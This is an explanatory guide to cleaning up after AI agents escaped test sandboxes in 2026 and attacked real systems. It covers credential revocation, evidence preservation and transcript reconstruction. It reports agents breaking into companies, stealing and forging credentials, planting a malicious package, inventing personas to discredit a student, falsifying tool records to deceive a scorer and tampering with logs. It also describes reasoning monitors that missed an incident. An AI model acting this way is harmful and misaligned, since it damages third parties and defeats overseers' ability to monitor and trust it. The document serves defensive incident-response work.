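# Cleaning up after an AI agent's actions outlast its sandbox

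## What remains after an agent is stopped

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an online service's programming interface. The organisation that runs it, its operator, usually confines it to a sandbox, a restricted environment that the agent's effects should not leave but sometimes do. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents they were testing had acted on systems belonging to other people. A remaining effect is any result of an agent's action that still exists outside the sandbox after the agent has stopped. Remediation is the work of dealing with remaining effects.

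Stopping an agent is technically simple. The model produces text, and a surrounding program reads it, carries out any tool call it contains, and returns the result to the model for the next step. If the operator ends that loop, nothing more happens in the sandbox, and deleting the sandbox deletes its files. But any changes the agent's tool calls made on another company's server remain. For example, if the agent registered an account with an online service, the service added a row to its own database, and that row does not depend on the agent's program still running.

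Credentials outlast a run for a similar reason. A credential is any secret that grants access, such as a password, key or token. Many services check only the secret, not who presents it, so a token that an agent copied to a public page works for anyone who reads the page.

The operator may also have a transcript, which records the messages and tool calls from one run and, if the operator keeps it, the reasoning the model wrote out. The transcript is often the best list of what there is to undo.

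### The incidents of 2026

The largest case involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym when agents reached the internet from their sandbox. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems to look for the benchmark's answers. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of this to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

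OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into the systems of three organisations during exercises that should have had no internet connection. A wider search later found a fourth case, from January 2026. In each exercise, the model's task was to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target, but it went on to attack real ones.

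AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so its case involved no escape. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents used that access against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

### Five kinds of remaining effect

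What these agents left behind falls into five kinds, and they differ a good deal in what anyone can do about them.

The first effect that can remain is continued access. On 19 July, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, agents running a different OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of a cache on OpenAI's own package server. A signing key is a secret that lets whoever holds it issue tokens that other systems accept. The agents used the material to make new tokens and became administrators of the server. In one respect, this kind of access is the easiest effect to remove. Once the owner cancels a credential, every copy of it stops working, so the owner needs to know which credentials to cancel but not where the copies are.

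Planted artifacts are things an agent created or altered on another system: accounts, files, packages, scheduled jobs, or instructions to later agents. On Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's agents installed a script that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands and ran any it found. Such a script can keep running long after the agent that wrote it has stopped. Other artifacts do nothing until someone uses them. One agent made its own container image (a ready-to-run bundle of software) and caused OpenAI's package server to store it under the name of a trusted image. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the substitute, though the next one to request the trusted image could have received it. Deleting a planted artifact removes it completely, but unlike with credentials, someone has to find it first.

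An agent can also change existing data or settings. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a nearly identical name and deleted a user account from its live service. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 altered the settings of a stranger's system to make it easier to get into. Anthropic reports both in a later assessment of all four cases. Whether such a change can be undone depends on whether the prior state, meaning the value or version before the change, is still available. If a backup holds the deleted account, the company can restore it. Otherwise, the company can open a new account for the user and explain what happened. This is a compensating action, meaning a new action that offsets one that can't be undone.

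Nobody can take back copied information. OpenAI's agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face. They also moved some private data out through public places, including an encrypted 16-megabyte archive that they uploaded in five parts to a public dataset. The operator can delete the copies it holds, and a hosting service can take down the ones it finds, but neither can show that no other copy exists. The owner of a copied credential can make the copy useless by replacing the credential, but there is no equivalent remedy for source code or for the users' email addresses that Opus 4.7 downloaded in bulk.

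The remaining effects are on people. In AISI's evaluation, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned a maintainer of the open-source project that the agent's contribution contained malware. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent then commented from a second, invented account to try to discredit the student. A diagram from AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026), shows that the agent had also emailed both of the project's maintainers under fabricated personas. An operator can offset some of this by telling the maintainers which accounts were false and correcting the public record about the student. The operator can't give back the hours these people spent, and a correction may not restore any trust the project lost in contributions from strangers.

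One action can leave several of these effects. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, was a planted artifact. It also copied a security company's credentials, which gave the model access to that company's systems. Removing the package did not revoke those credentials. An inventory that lists one remedy for each action will therefore omit problems that an inventory of effects would include.

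### Containment, eradication and recovery

Security teams had a vocabulary for this work well before AI agents appeared. The usual reference is Special Publication 800-61, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The current edition, Revision 3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025).

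In incident response, containment means preventing an incident from expanding, for example by quarantining malware, moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, or halting an infected container. Eradication means mitigating the incident's effects. Responders delete malware, disable breached accounts, and find and deal with every vulnerability the intruder exploited. To do this, they have to identify all the affected machines and services, including those with no reported problems. Recovery means restoring systems to normal operation and confirming that they work normally. Responders restore from clean backups, rebuild machines, replace compromised files, and change passwords. After an especially sophisticated intrusion, they may also have to replace hardware.

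The 2012 edition put all three into a single phase of a cycle, after detection and before a review of lessons learned. Revision 3 divides them between two of the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: containment and eradication belong to Respond, and recovery has its own Function, Recover. When NIST wrote the older guide, incidents were relatively rare and responders usually finished within a day or two. NIST made the change because recovery now often takes weeks or months, so organisations cannot leave the review of lessons until the end.

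Stopping the agent is only part of containment, because a working credential or a running script can still expand the incident with no agent attached. The stages also overlap in practice. Nelson and colleagues list disabling breached accounts under eradication and changing passwords under recovery, but someone who suspects that an intruder still has a working password is unlikely to wait until recovery to change it. Completing the stages once also does not guarantee that the problem is over. OpenAI cleaned up an earlier compromise of its package server on 5 July, and agents were misusing the same service again three days later.

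Responders have to balance speed and thoroughness throughout. Nelson and colleagues advise them to weigh a quick recovery against a fuller investigation, and warn that a superficial search for signs of the intruder on other potential targets can let an incident continue there unnoticed. The stages deal well with access, artifacts and altered data, but less well with copied information and effects on people. For those, the guide relies mostly on communication, above all on notifying affected third parties, because responders can offer little else.

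### How an agent differs from other intruders

NIST's guide takes its definition of an incident from US law. An incident is roughly an occurrence that jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that violates security policy. The definition does not require intent, so a test that accidentally reaches someone else's server qualifies. But every example in the guide involves an attacker, and the 2026 cases differ from these examples in several ways that matter for cleanup.

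An intrusion may involve many agents. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside researchers who examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI, counted about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes that shared an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the same thing as "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". Stopping one run in such a group achieves little, and later runs can use what it leaves behind. AISI saw this on a small scale when one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and followed them. Anthropic's incidents, however, each involved one Claude instance working alone, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours.

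An agent's speed also makes cleanup harder. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour, day and night. The agents once went from running code in a single worker process to administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. A person reading a log at normal speed would fall behind an intruder like this while it was still active, and would afterwards have to check thousands of entries, any of which might record something left behind.

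Responders may, however, have a transcript of what the agent did, which victims of human intruders almost never get. But the operator holds the transcript, while the damage is somewhere else. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had been involved, and OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the intrusion until 20 July. Operators may also hold so many transcripts that they overlook the one that matters. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs but missed a batch that contained the January incident. Anthropic came across that batch in August, when whatever the model had altered in January had been in place for about seven months, unless the owner had noticed and fixed it. Anthropic later widened its search to some 481 million transcripts.

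The last difference is that the operator did not intend the harm, so it has good reason to stop the agent and, unlike a thief, to tell the victim what was taken. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its July disclosure had not detected anything until Anthropic told them. Nelson and colleagues recommend that every organisation have a way for outsiders to report possible incidents, such as an attack coming from one of the organisation's own systems. Anyone who operates agents needs that channel as much as the people and organisations those agents might affect.

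An operator's good intentions, however, do not reduce what the agent left behind or make it easier to interpret. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in any of its four incidents. But Greenblatt and colleagues found OpenAI's agents trying to tamper with logs as part of an effort to get cheated answers past the benchmark's scorer. In AISI's evaluation, when people publicly questioned the malicious contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so a responder relying only on the public page would have seen the edited version.

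## Stopping the agent and establishing what it did

The first task in a cleanup is to stop the agent without destroying evidence of its actions. Deleting the sandbox too early would remove files and running programs that could show what the agent did elsewhere. A sensible order is to halt the run and any related runs, cut their network paths, copy evidence that a restart would erase, freeze storage, and only then delete anything.

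### The first hours

To halt a run, the operator stops sending new input to the model and leaves the machine as it is. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable. Anthropic replayed parts of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but stopped in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

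On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found its malicious contribution to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, before it knew how much had gone wrong, AISI had stopped all related evaluations, disabled internal access to the most capable models, ended every run and isolated the machines involved. It reviewed all 122 runs afterwards. The agents' unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert.

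It can be hard to identify every related run. OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym runs soon after it began investigating an alert on 19 July. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every workload that used the same family of research models. But on 29 July they shut down one more version that was still handling a little traffic.

Cutting the sandbox's network access comes next, because programs that an agent started can keep running after the agent stops. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the full report of the investigation in which Greenblatt took part, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR describes a background program that one agent left behind. The program posted to the agents' message board whenever a common file-archiving tool ran, and one of its messages appeared about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript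 ended. METR could not tell whether the agent had stopped by then or whether the end of its transcript was missing, but cutting network access would have stopped the messages in either case.

Isolating a machine also preserves its memory, which switching it off would erase. The memory holds the list of running programs, details of open network connections and any keys that exist only there. An agent's container, the isolated environment its commands run in, can lose evidence even if nobody touches it. Some of OpenAI's containers reset during the July runs, and each reset wiped a recent stretch of the agent's transcript. METR estimates that 3–4% of the activity of agents using the message board disappeared this way.

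Some of this perishable evidence is on machines that belong to neither the operator nor the victim. OpenAI's agents ran much of their attack from a sandbox rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while working to stop the intrusion. It based its reconstruction on those logs, according to its technical timeline of 27 July, which Schneier quotes at length. If someone had deleted the sandbox first, Hugging Face would have had little more than its own logs.

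Freezing storage means keeping an unaltered copy of the disks and databases before anyone repairs them. When OpenAI found its package server compromised on 5 July, it took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day it switched to a freshly initialised server. METR, an outside investigator, reports that the switch erased the messages agents had left on an earlier board. The preserved storage may still have contained those messages, but METR saw no board activity from before the switch.

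OpenAI learned what its agents had done from files in an account on an outside storage service, which the agents had used as a staging area. OpenAI later preserved the public files there as part of removing them. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them in response to its own intrusion. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. If responders had deleted the files without preserving them, they would have lost the evidence linking the agents to the intrusion.

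Revoking credentials can go ahead while the copying is under way, since it stops access without erasing the records of past use.

### Evicting at once or watching first

Responders who find an intruder can evict it immediately, or leave it active for a while and watch. The case for watching is that an incomplete eviction warns the intruder. A person who loses one account may switch to another that the responders don't know about, or start erasing traces. Watching can reveal the intruder's other ways in, so responders can close them all at once.

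The behaviour of OpenAI's agents gives this argument some support. METR looked at how the remaining agents reacted when Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. One considered creating a new token to replace an expired one. Another assumed the errors were due to maintenance and decided to wait. A third posted on the message board that a Hugging Face token had stopped working. Closing a single route may therefore only prompt agents to look for another, and one agent can alert all the others on the board with a single post.

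The main argument for evicting an agent at once is how fast it can act. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the 27 July document, lists 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, or about 320 an hour on the second day. Watching for an hour that day would have added hundreds of actions for responders to trace, while the agents kept gaining access to new systems. The same summary lists cleanup among the agents' activities on 13 July, so responders who wait can lose evidence as well as gain it.

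Whether to wait also depends on who is watching. A victim that delays mainly risks its own systems, but an operator that lets its agent continue risks other people's systems, usually without their knowledge. The operator also has less to learn by waiting, because it already has the transcripts. If the model remains available, the operator can investigate the agent's behaviour afterwards by replaying a transcript up to some point and changing what the model reads next, as Anthropic did. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its main research model after the incident, which was a reasonable precaution but meant that METR could not query the model.

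OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a run continue shows the risk of doing so. A monitoring tool had detected an agent scanning the research network for open ports. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, but agents had obtained administrator credentials for the server the day before. By 4 July, they had installed plugins that let them run commands on the server, and their traffic had made it unavailable. Responders discovered the administrator-level compromise on 5 July, eight days after the first alert.

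OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the message board was. It does not describe leaving the run active as a deliberate choice to observe it. Stopping that run would probably have reduced the damage to the package server, but it might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from later runs exploiting a different flaw. Leaving an agent active is useful only if someone is recording its actions, understands them, and can cut it off quickly.

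Anthropic, by contrast, stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing its transcripts, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. It did not identify the three incidents until the next day. The runs responsible were already over, so there was nothing to watch, but other evaluations might have had the same faulty network settings. Stopping them delayed some research, but for an operator such a delay usually does little harm compared with another intrusion.

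A middle course is to block all outside traffic and leave the sandbox running. Responders can then observe the programs inside without putting anyone outside it at risk. An agent might notice that it has lost its connection and behave differently, but by then it can do much less harm.

### Rebuilding the sequence of events

Once the agent has stopped, responders need a list of what it changed. They build the list from two kinds of record: the operator's transcripts, and the logs of the services the agent reached. (What those logs should contain, and for how long, is a question of design that has to be settled before an incident.)

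The first step is to gather the records, and it is easy to gather too few. OpenAI initially gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of known intrusion steps. To check the selection, METR took 100 random messages from the agents' board and tried to find the run that had written each one. The results suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing, and OpenAI estimated from a larger check that only about 30% was present. OpenAI then searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the board's location and found 1,196, most of them new. METR repeated its test on the combined set of about 1,300. It found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, traced six more to an agent or to a script an agent had written, and could not trace the last one.

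The first selection failed because it relied on what investigators already knew about the attack, so it would miss a run that contributed in an unfamiliar way. The second used something nearly all the participants had in common, so investigators did not have to guess what each one had done.

The next step is to align the clocks. Each service records times by its own clock, perhaps in a different time zone, and a transcript may not record when each action happened. METR's transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so METR looked for places where an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. It then estimated the times between those points by counting the steps.

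METR tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy in long stretches without any. The agents averaged about 27 actions every five minutes on 11 July, so responders cannot pair a command with its effect by time alone. They also need something distinctive that appears in both records, such as a filename, an account name or part of a message.

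The third step is to match commands to their effects. Hugging Face mapped the entries in the agents' logs to individual commands, then compared them with logs from its servers and public API. It grouped the roughly 17,600 actions it recovered into about 6,280 clusters.

Many commands have no matching effect, so counting commands can badly overstate how much there is to clean up. Hugging Face said that most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune. Fortune's account also mentions a setting, DryRun=True, that makes a system simulate an action without carrying it out. When METR tried to list the agents' messages from their transcripts, it got about 110,000, while the board contained a little over 70,000 messages and files. METR thinks much of the excess came from messages that agents tried to post but couldn't.

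The reverse case, an effect with no matching command, is more worrying. It may mean that a transcript is missing or incomplete, or that a program the agent left behind is still active. Somebody else could also have caused it. Responders should keep the effect on the list until they can explain it.

The last step is to turn the matched actions into an inventory of every system, credential and object the agent touched. Entries for three actions that OpenAI describes might look like this:

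| Action | Systems | Credential used | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded a private 731-megabyte benchmark file | The rented sandbox on Modal; a Hugging Face user's account; OpenAI's package server, which relayed a second download | A token forged with Hugging Face's signing material | The original file and both downloaded copies |
| Copied rows from a private dataset into a public one | Hugging Face's dataset service | A credential from a production server | The private rows; the public copy |
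| Changed a private code repository and set off its automated tests | Hugging Face's source-code repositories | A recovered authentication key | A branch, a draft code submission and a test run |

Separate columns let one person revoke credentials while another looks for copied data. Each action needs more than one entry under "systems". In the first row, for example, someone who examined only Hugging Face's user account would miss the copy that passed through OpenAI's server.

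The inventory should record what happened as well as what remains. According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes in its code, but OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and that the branch was later deleted without being merged. The accounts are compatible if Hugging Face was describing what it found still in place. The branch had also started a test run that contacted an outside address, and effects like this can remain elsewhere after the branch is gone.

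Responders can sometimes also establish what an agent didn't do. OpenAI's agents read one of Hugging Face's internal databases, but network records showed that nobody had extracted its contents in bulk. A transcript with no sign of copying would have been much weaker evidence.

### Language models as investigators

Hugging Face ran language models over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the agent touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the days it would have taken by hand.

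A large part of the work was decoding, because the agents had split much of their traffic into pieces, then compressed and encrypted it. Searching the logs for readable passwords or tokens found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered once they had reproduced the agents' key, noze reports.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, which noze identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

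METR had the same trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI let METR use a version without the cybersecurity filters. Most victims could not arrange such access during an emergency. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. Hugging Face recommends preparing before an incident by choosing and testing a model that can run in-house.

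These models make mistakes that are hard to spot. METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access over six days, and its analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, which METR did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its write-up of a code submission to Hugging Face did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive.

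It seems safer to rely on a model to decode a file than to judge whether an action was harmless. People can check the decoding by opening the file or matching a recovered token to one the victim issued. A judgement that an action was harmless is much harder to check, and if it is wrong, the cleanup list will omit a remaining effect. People should therefore read at least a sample of the actions the model dismisses.

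### Searching for incidents nobody has reported

Hugging Face knew that it had suffered an intrusion and roughly when, whereas Anthropic had to search far more records to find out whether any incidents had occurred.

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but this review missed the batch that contained the January incident. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. It noticed the missing batch only while assembling material for a separate METR investigation. Its July post had dated the earliest incidents to April.

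Anthropic gives few details of how the agent overlooked these transcripts. The failure seems to have been in choosing which records to examine, rather than in judging the ones it read. That kind of error is hard to detect from the results, because the reported totals of 141,006 runs examined and three incidents found can be correct and still make the search sound more complete than it was.

The second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of subagents, which are agents started by another agent to do part of its work. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

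Scanning for addresses was a sensible first step because it did not depend on how a model described its situation. Anthropic also tested some new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and found that these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, the monitors treated this as true and found no real harm. The two-stage search did find the incident, but its second stage still relied on a model's judgement.

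Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the search found everything. A search that had an 80% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). These four also had a lot in common, since they all came from evaluations built by the same partner, and a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

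The severity threshold also affects cleanup. A search for serious intrusions may miss a run that only registered an account or uploaded a file somewhere, but the account or file is still there and someone may have to remove it.

### How far transcripts can be trusted

A transcript combines three things that deserve different amounts of trust: the model's reasoning, the commands it issued, and the results that came back.

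The agent's reasoning is the least reliable guide to what happened. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each command from its incident, one at a time and without context. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in its reasoning only three times, in about 1% of its actions. An investigator who relied on that reasoning could conclude that the agent never left the exercise. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's statements.

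The commands and results in a transcript can be falsified, even though a program records them automatically. METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed the word "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". By 11 July, agents had a method that could make one command appear in the transcript while a different one ran.

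The agents were preparing to deceive the benchmark's automated scorer, which they wrongly expected to read their transcripts. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the same transcripts. METR looked for subtler cases and found none, but it acknowledged that its search had missed at least one known falsification and that a good enough forgery might leave no evidence.

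OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR, however, says that agents altered outputs in the actual transcripts OpenAI gave it. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither document explains the difference.

Both statements could be true in at least two ways. OpenAI's graders and monitors might use a separate record that the agents could not reach. Or OpenAI might mean that nobody altered the log after it was written. In that case, the log could accurately preserve a false result that the agent's tampering had caused the tool to return. METR's findings fit this second reading in one respect. Agents often edited log files inside their containers, but those edits did not affect the transcripts METR received, and METR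 found no successful rewriting of earlier entries.

Even an intact transcript can be wrong about what happened on another machine, which is a serious problem for cleanup. Responders should treat the transcript as a good source of leads and confirm any important entry with an action log, a record kept by a system other than the agent.

Agents may also be able to tamper with action logs. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the machines running it. METR saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages before 13 July, but it had no transcripts from 19 July. It considers significant tampering unlikely but says it cannot rule it out. A log kept on a system the agents never controlled would be more reliable evidence.

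### Estimating what both records missed

Comparing two records can also give a rough idea of how much is missing from both. Suppose an agent's transcripts show 90 outside writes (changes it made on other people's systems), the logs of those services show 80, and 72 writes appear in both.

The service logs provide a test of the transcripts. Of the 80 writes in the logs, the transcripts contain 72, or 90%. If the transcripts also contain 90% of all the writes, then the 90 they show imply a total of 100. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

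90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100

The two records show 90 and 80 writes, with 72 in both, so responders already know of 98 different writes. An estimated two more appear in neither record.

| | In service logs | Not in service logs |
|---|---|---|
| **In transcripts** | 72 | 18 |
| **Not in transcripts** | 8 | 2 (estimated) |

Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones appear in the next catch.

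The calculation assumes that the two records miss writes independently, so that a write missing from the transcripts is no more likely than any other to be missing from the logs. With an agent, that assumption is often false. Suppose the agent made another 20 writes to a service that keeps no logs, and a container reset soon afterward erased that part of the transcript. The true total would be 120, but none of the 20 would appear in either record, so the three counts would stay at 90, 80 and 72, and the estimate would still be 100. Responders would think they were missing two writes when they were missing 22.

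The sample size does not help with this. With these counts, chance alone would shift the estimate by only about three writes in either direction, which makes it look more precise than it is. It is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum, provided that the matching is accurate. If responders failed to recognise four of the 72 shared writes, the formula would give about 106, which is too high. If they wrongly paired different writes, the total would be too low.

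METR's test with 100 messages was a simpler version of this comparison and had a similar weakness. METR could identify which agents wrote nearly all the messages, which is good evidence that it had the transcripts of nearly all the agents using the board. But OpenAI had found most of those transcripts by searching for mentions of the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could be missing from both the messages and the transcripts. METR did find agents communicating through other services, though it believes these carried only a small share of the traffic.

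High overlap is therefore a reason to look for a third source without the same gaps. Network traffic records might show connections to a service that keeps no logs. The owners of the affected systems may also know of changes that appear in neither record, and they can search for more once someone tells them what to look for.

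## Revoking credentials

Responders can start revoking credentials before the inventory is complete. Revoking a credential makes it stop working, while rotating it means replacing it with a new one and revoking the old one. Responders can easily leave a rotation half done by issuing a new key and moving every program to it without revoking the old key. Everything then appears to work, but an agent that copied the old key still has access.

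An operator can directly revoke only its own credentials. If its agent took credentials from another organisation, the operator has to tell the owner or the issuer which ones were taken and wait for them to act.

### How each kind of credential stops working

How quickly an owner can cancel a credential depends on how services check it. Some services look up the secret in their own records on every request, so deleting the record makes the next request fail. Others check only a digital signature, so there is no record to delete.

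Services usually check passwords and API keys (long random strings that programs present instead of a password) against stored records. Logging in with a password starts a session, which lets the browser or program continue without the password. On some services, changing the password leaves those sessions open, so responders should also sign the account out everywhere. Many services let a customer hold two API keys at once so that programs can switch to the new one without interruption. The old key works until someone deletes it.

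Access and refresh tokens come from OAuth, a standard that gives a program limited access to an account without the account's password. The program sends an access token with each request. When that token expires, often after about an hour, the program uses a longer-lived refresh token to get another. Under RFC 7009, the internet standard for revoking these tokens, the program sends the unwanted token to a dedicated address at the issuer. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens, so an access token can keep working after someone revokes the refresh token behind it. Under the standard, the server also reports success when it receives an invalid token, so a responder who pastes in a damaged copy gets the same reply as one who has revoked a working token.

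Many access tokens are self-contained. They hold the user's identity, permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's signature, so a service can check them without contacting the issuer. This makes checking fast, but the issuer can't withdraw a token by deleting a record. Services can check every request against a list of cancelled tokens, which makes checking somewhat slower. Otherwise, the options are to replace the signing key or wait for the token to expire. Once services stop trusting the old key, every token signed with it fails, including those of legitimate users, who have to sign in again. Services often keep their own copy of the issuer's current keys, so old tokens may continue to work until those copies refresh.

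Waiting for tokens to expire is useless if the agent has the signing key, because it can make new ones. According to noze, the agent that broke into Hugging Face recovered such a key and from then on made its own short-lived tokens.

The Shared Signals Framework, an online identity standard from the OpenID Foundation, partly addresses the delay. It lets an issuer send signed notices to the services that accept its logins, for example when it ends a session or a user's credential changes. Each service can then end its own sessions without waiting for a token to expire. This works only if both sides set up the connection before the incident, and each service decides how to respond to a notice.

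Cloud providers give programs temporary credentials that expire automatically. On Amazon Web Services, the credentials for a role (a set of permissions that a program can take on) last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, and an administrator cannot delete them individually. To revoke them early, the administrator adds a rule to the role that refuses all credentials issued before a chosen time. Legitimate programs using the role also lose access until they request new credentials. On Google Cloud, deleting the long-lived key of a service account (an account for a program instead of a person) does not cancel the short-lived tokens already obtained with that key. To stop those, the administrator has to disable or delete the account.

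Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of machines, has its own service accounts. Newer tokens for these accounts expire, and Kubernetes usually ties each one to a pod, the small group of containers that uses it. If an administrator deletes the pod, Kubernetes rejects the token. Older tokens have no expiry date and work until someone deletes the stored secret or the account, so responders need to know which type the agent took.

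Some VPN keys are used only to add new devices to a private network. Tailscale, which makes the network software that Hugging Face used, reports that the agent enrolled 181 machines with one stolen key. Revoking such a key prevents further enrolments, but machines that have already joined have their own credentials, and an administrator must remove them separately. The figure is uncertain, because noze describes the 181 as devices the agent could reach, not devices it had added. If noze is right, Hugging Face had perhaps a handful of intruding machines to remove, rather than 181, and up to 181 of its own to inspect.

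SSH keys, which people and programs use to log in to remote machines, come in pairs. The user keeps the private half, and every server that accepts the key has a copy of the public half. To revoke the key, an administrator deletes the public half from each of those servers and closes any open sessions. An organisation without a central list of keys has to search every server for copies.

People can also authorise an outside app to act on their account, for instance to edit their code. The app holds its own tokens, so changing the account's password often leaves the app's access in place. The user or an administrator has to remove the app in the account's settings. If an intruder has the app's private key, every account that installed the app is at risk, and the app's developer should delete the key. According to noze, the agent at Hugging Face compromised, among other things, an app for GitHub,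 the code-hosting service, with permission to change the company's code. GitHub apps use their private key to obtain tokens that last an hour, so a stolen token may still work until it expires, even after the developer deletes the key.

### From one credential to the next

The list of credentials to revoke should include every credential the agent could read, whether or not a log shows anyone using it. The agent may have passed on credentials it didn't use, or left them somewhere for a later run to find. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. OpenAI reports that the agent checked that the accounts could write to the platform, then posted the credentials to the agents' message board. Any agent that read the board could have used them.

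Even one machine can hold many credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) examined machines compromised in the Shai-Hulud 2 software supply-chain attack. Of these, 44% held more than ten secrets and 5% held over 100. Most were automated build machines, not people's laptops, so asking employees which passwords they had saved would have missed much of what was exposed.

Responders then determine what each credential on the list can unlock and what it can issue. At Hugging Face, one secret belonged to a tool that managed access to Kubernetes clusters. With it, the agent could list about 54 destinations, according to OpenAI. When agents later attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, they obtained tokens, including some for the company's secrets management service, which stores other credentials. Tailscale describes a similar store at Hugging Face that held 136 keys, including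 the VPN key.

Suppose an agent read eight credentials, one of which opens a store of 40 secrets. Two of those secrets are also among the other seven credentials. Adding 8 and 40 would count those two twice, so 46 credentials need rotating (8 + 40 − 2).

| Credentials | Number |
|---|---|
| The one that opens the store | 1 |
| Read directly, and not in the store | 5 |
| Read directly, and also in the store | 2 |
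| Only in the store | 38 |
| **Total to rotate** | **46** |

If responders rotated only the eight credentials that appear in the transcript, the other 38 would still work. They also have to check what each of the 46 opens, since one might lead to another credential store. They can stop when a pass through the list adds no new credentials.

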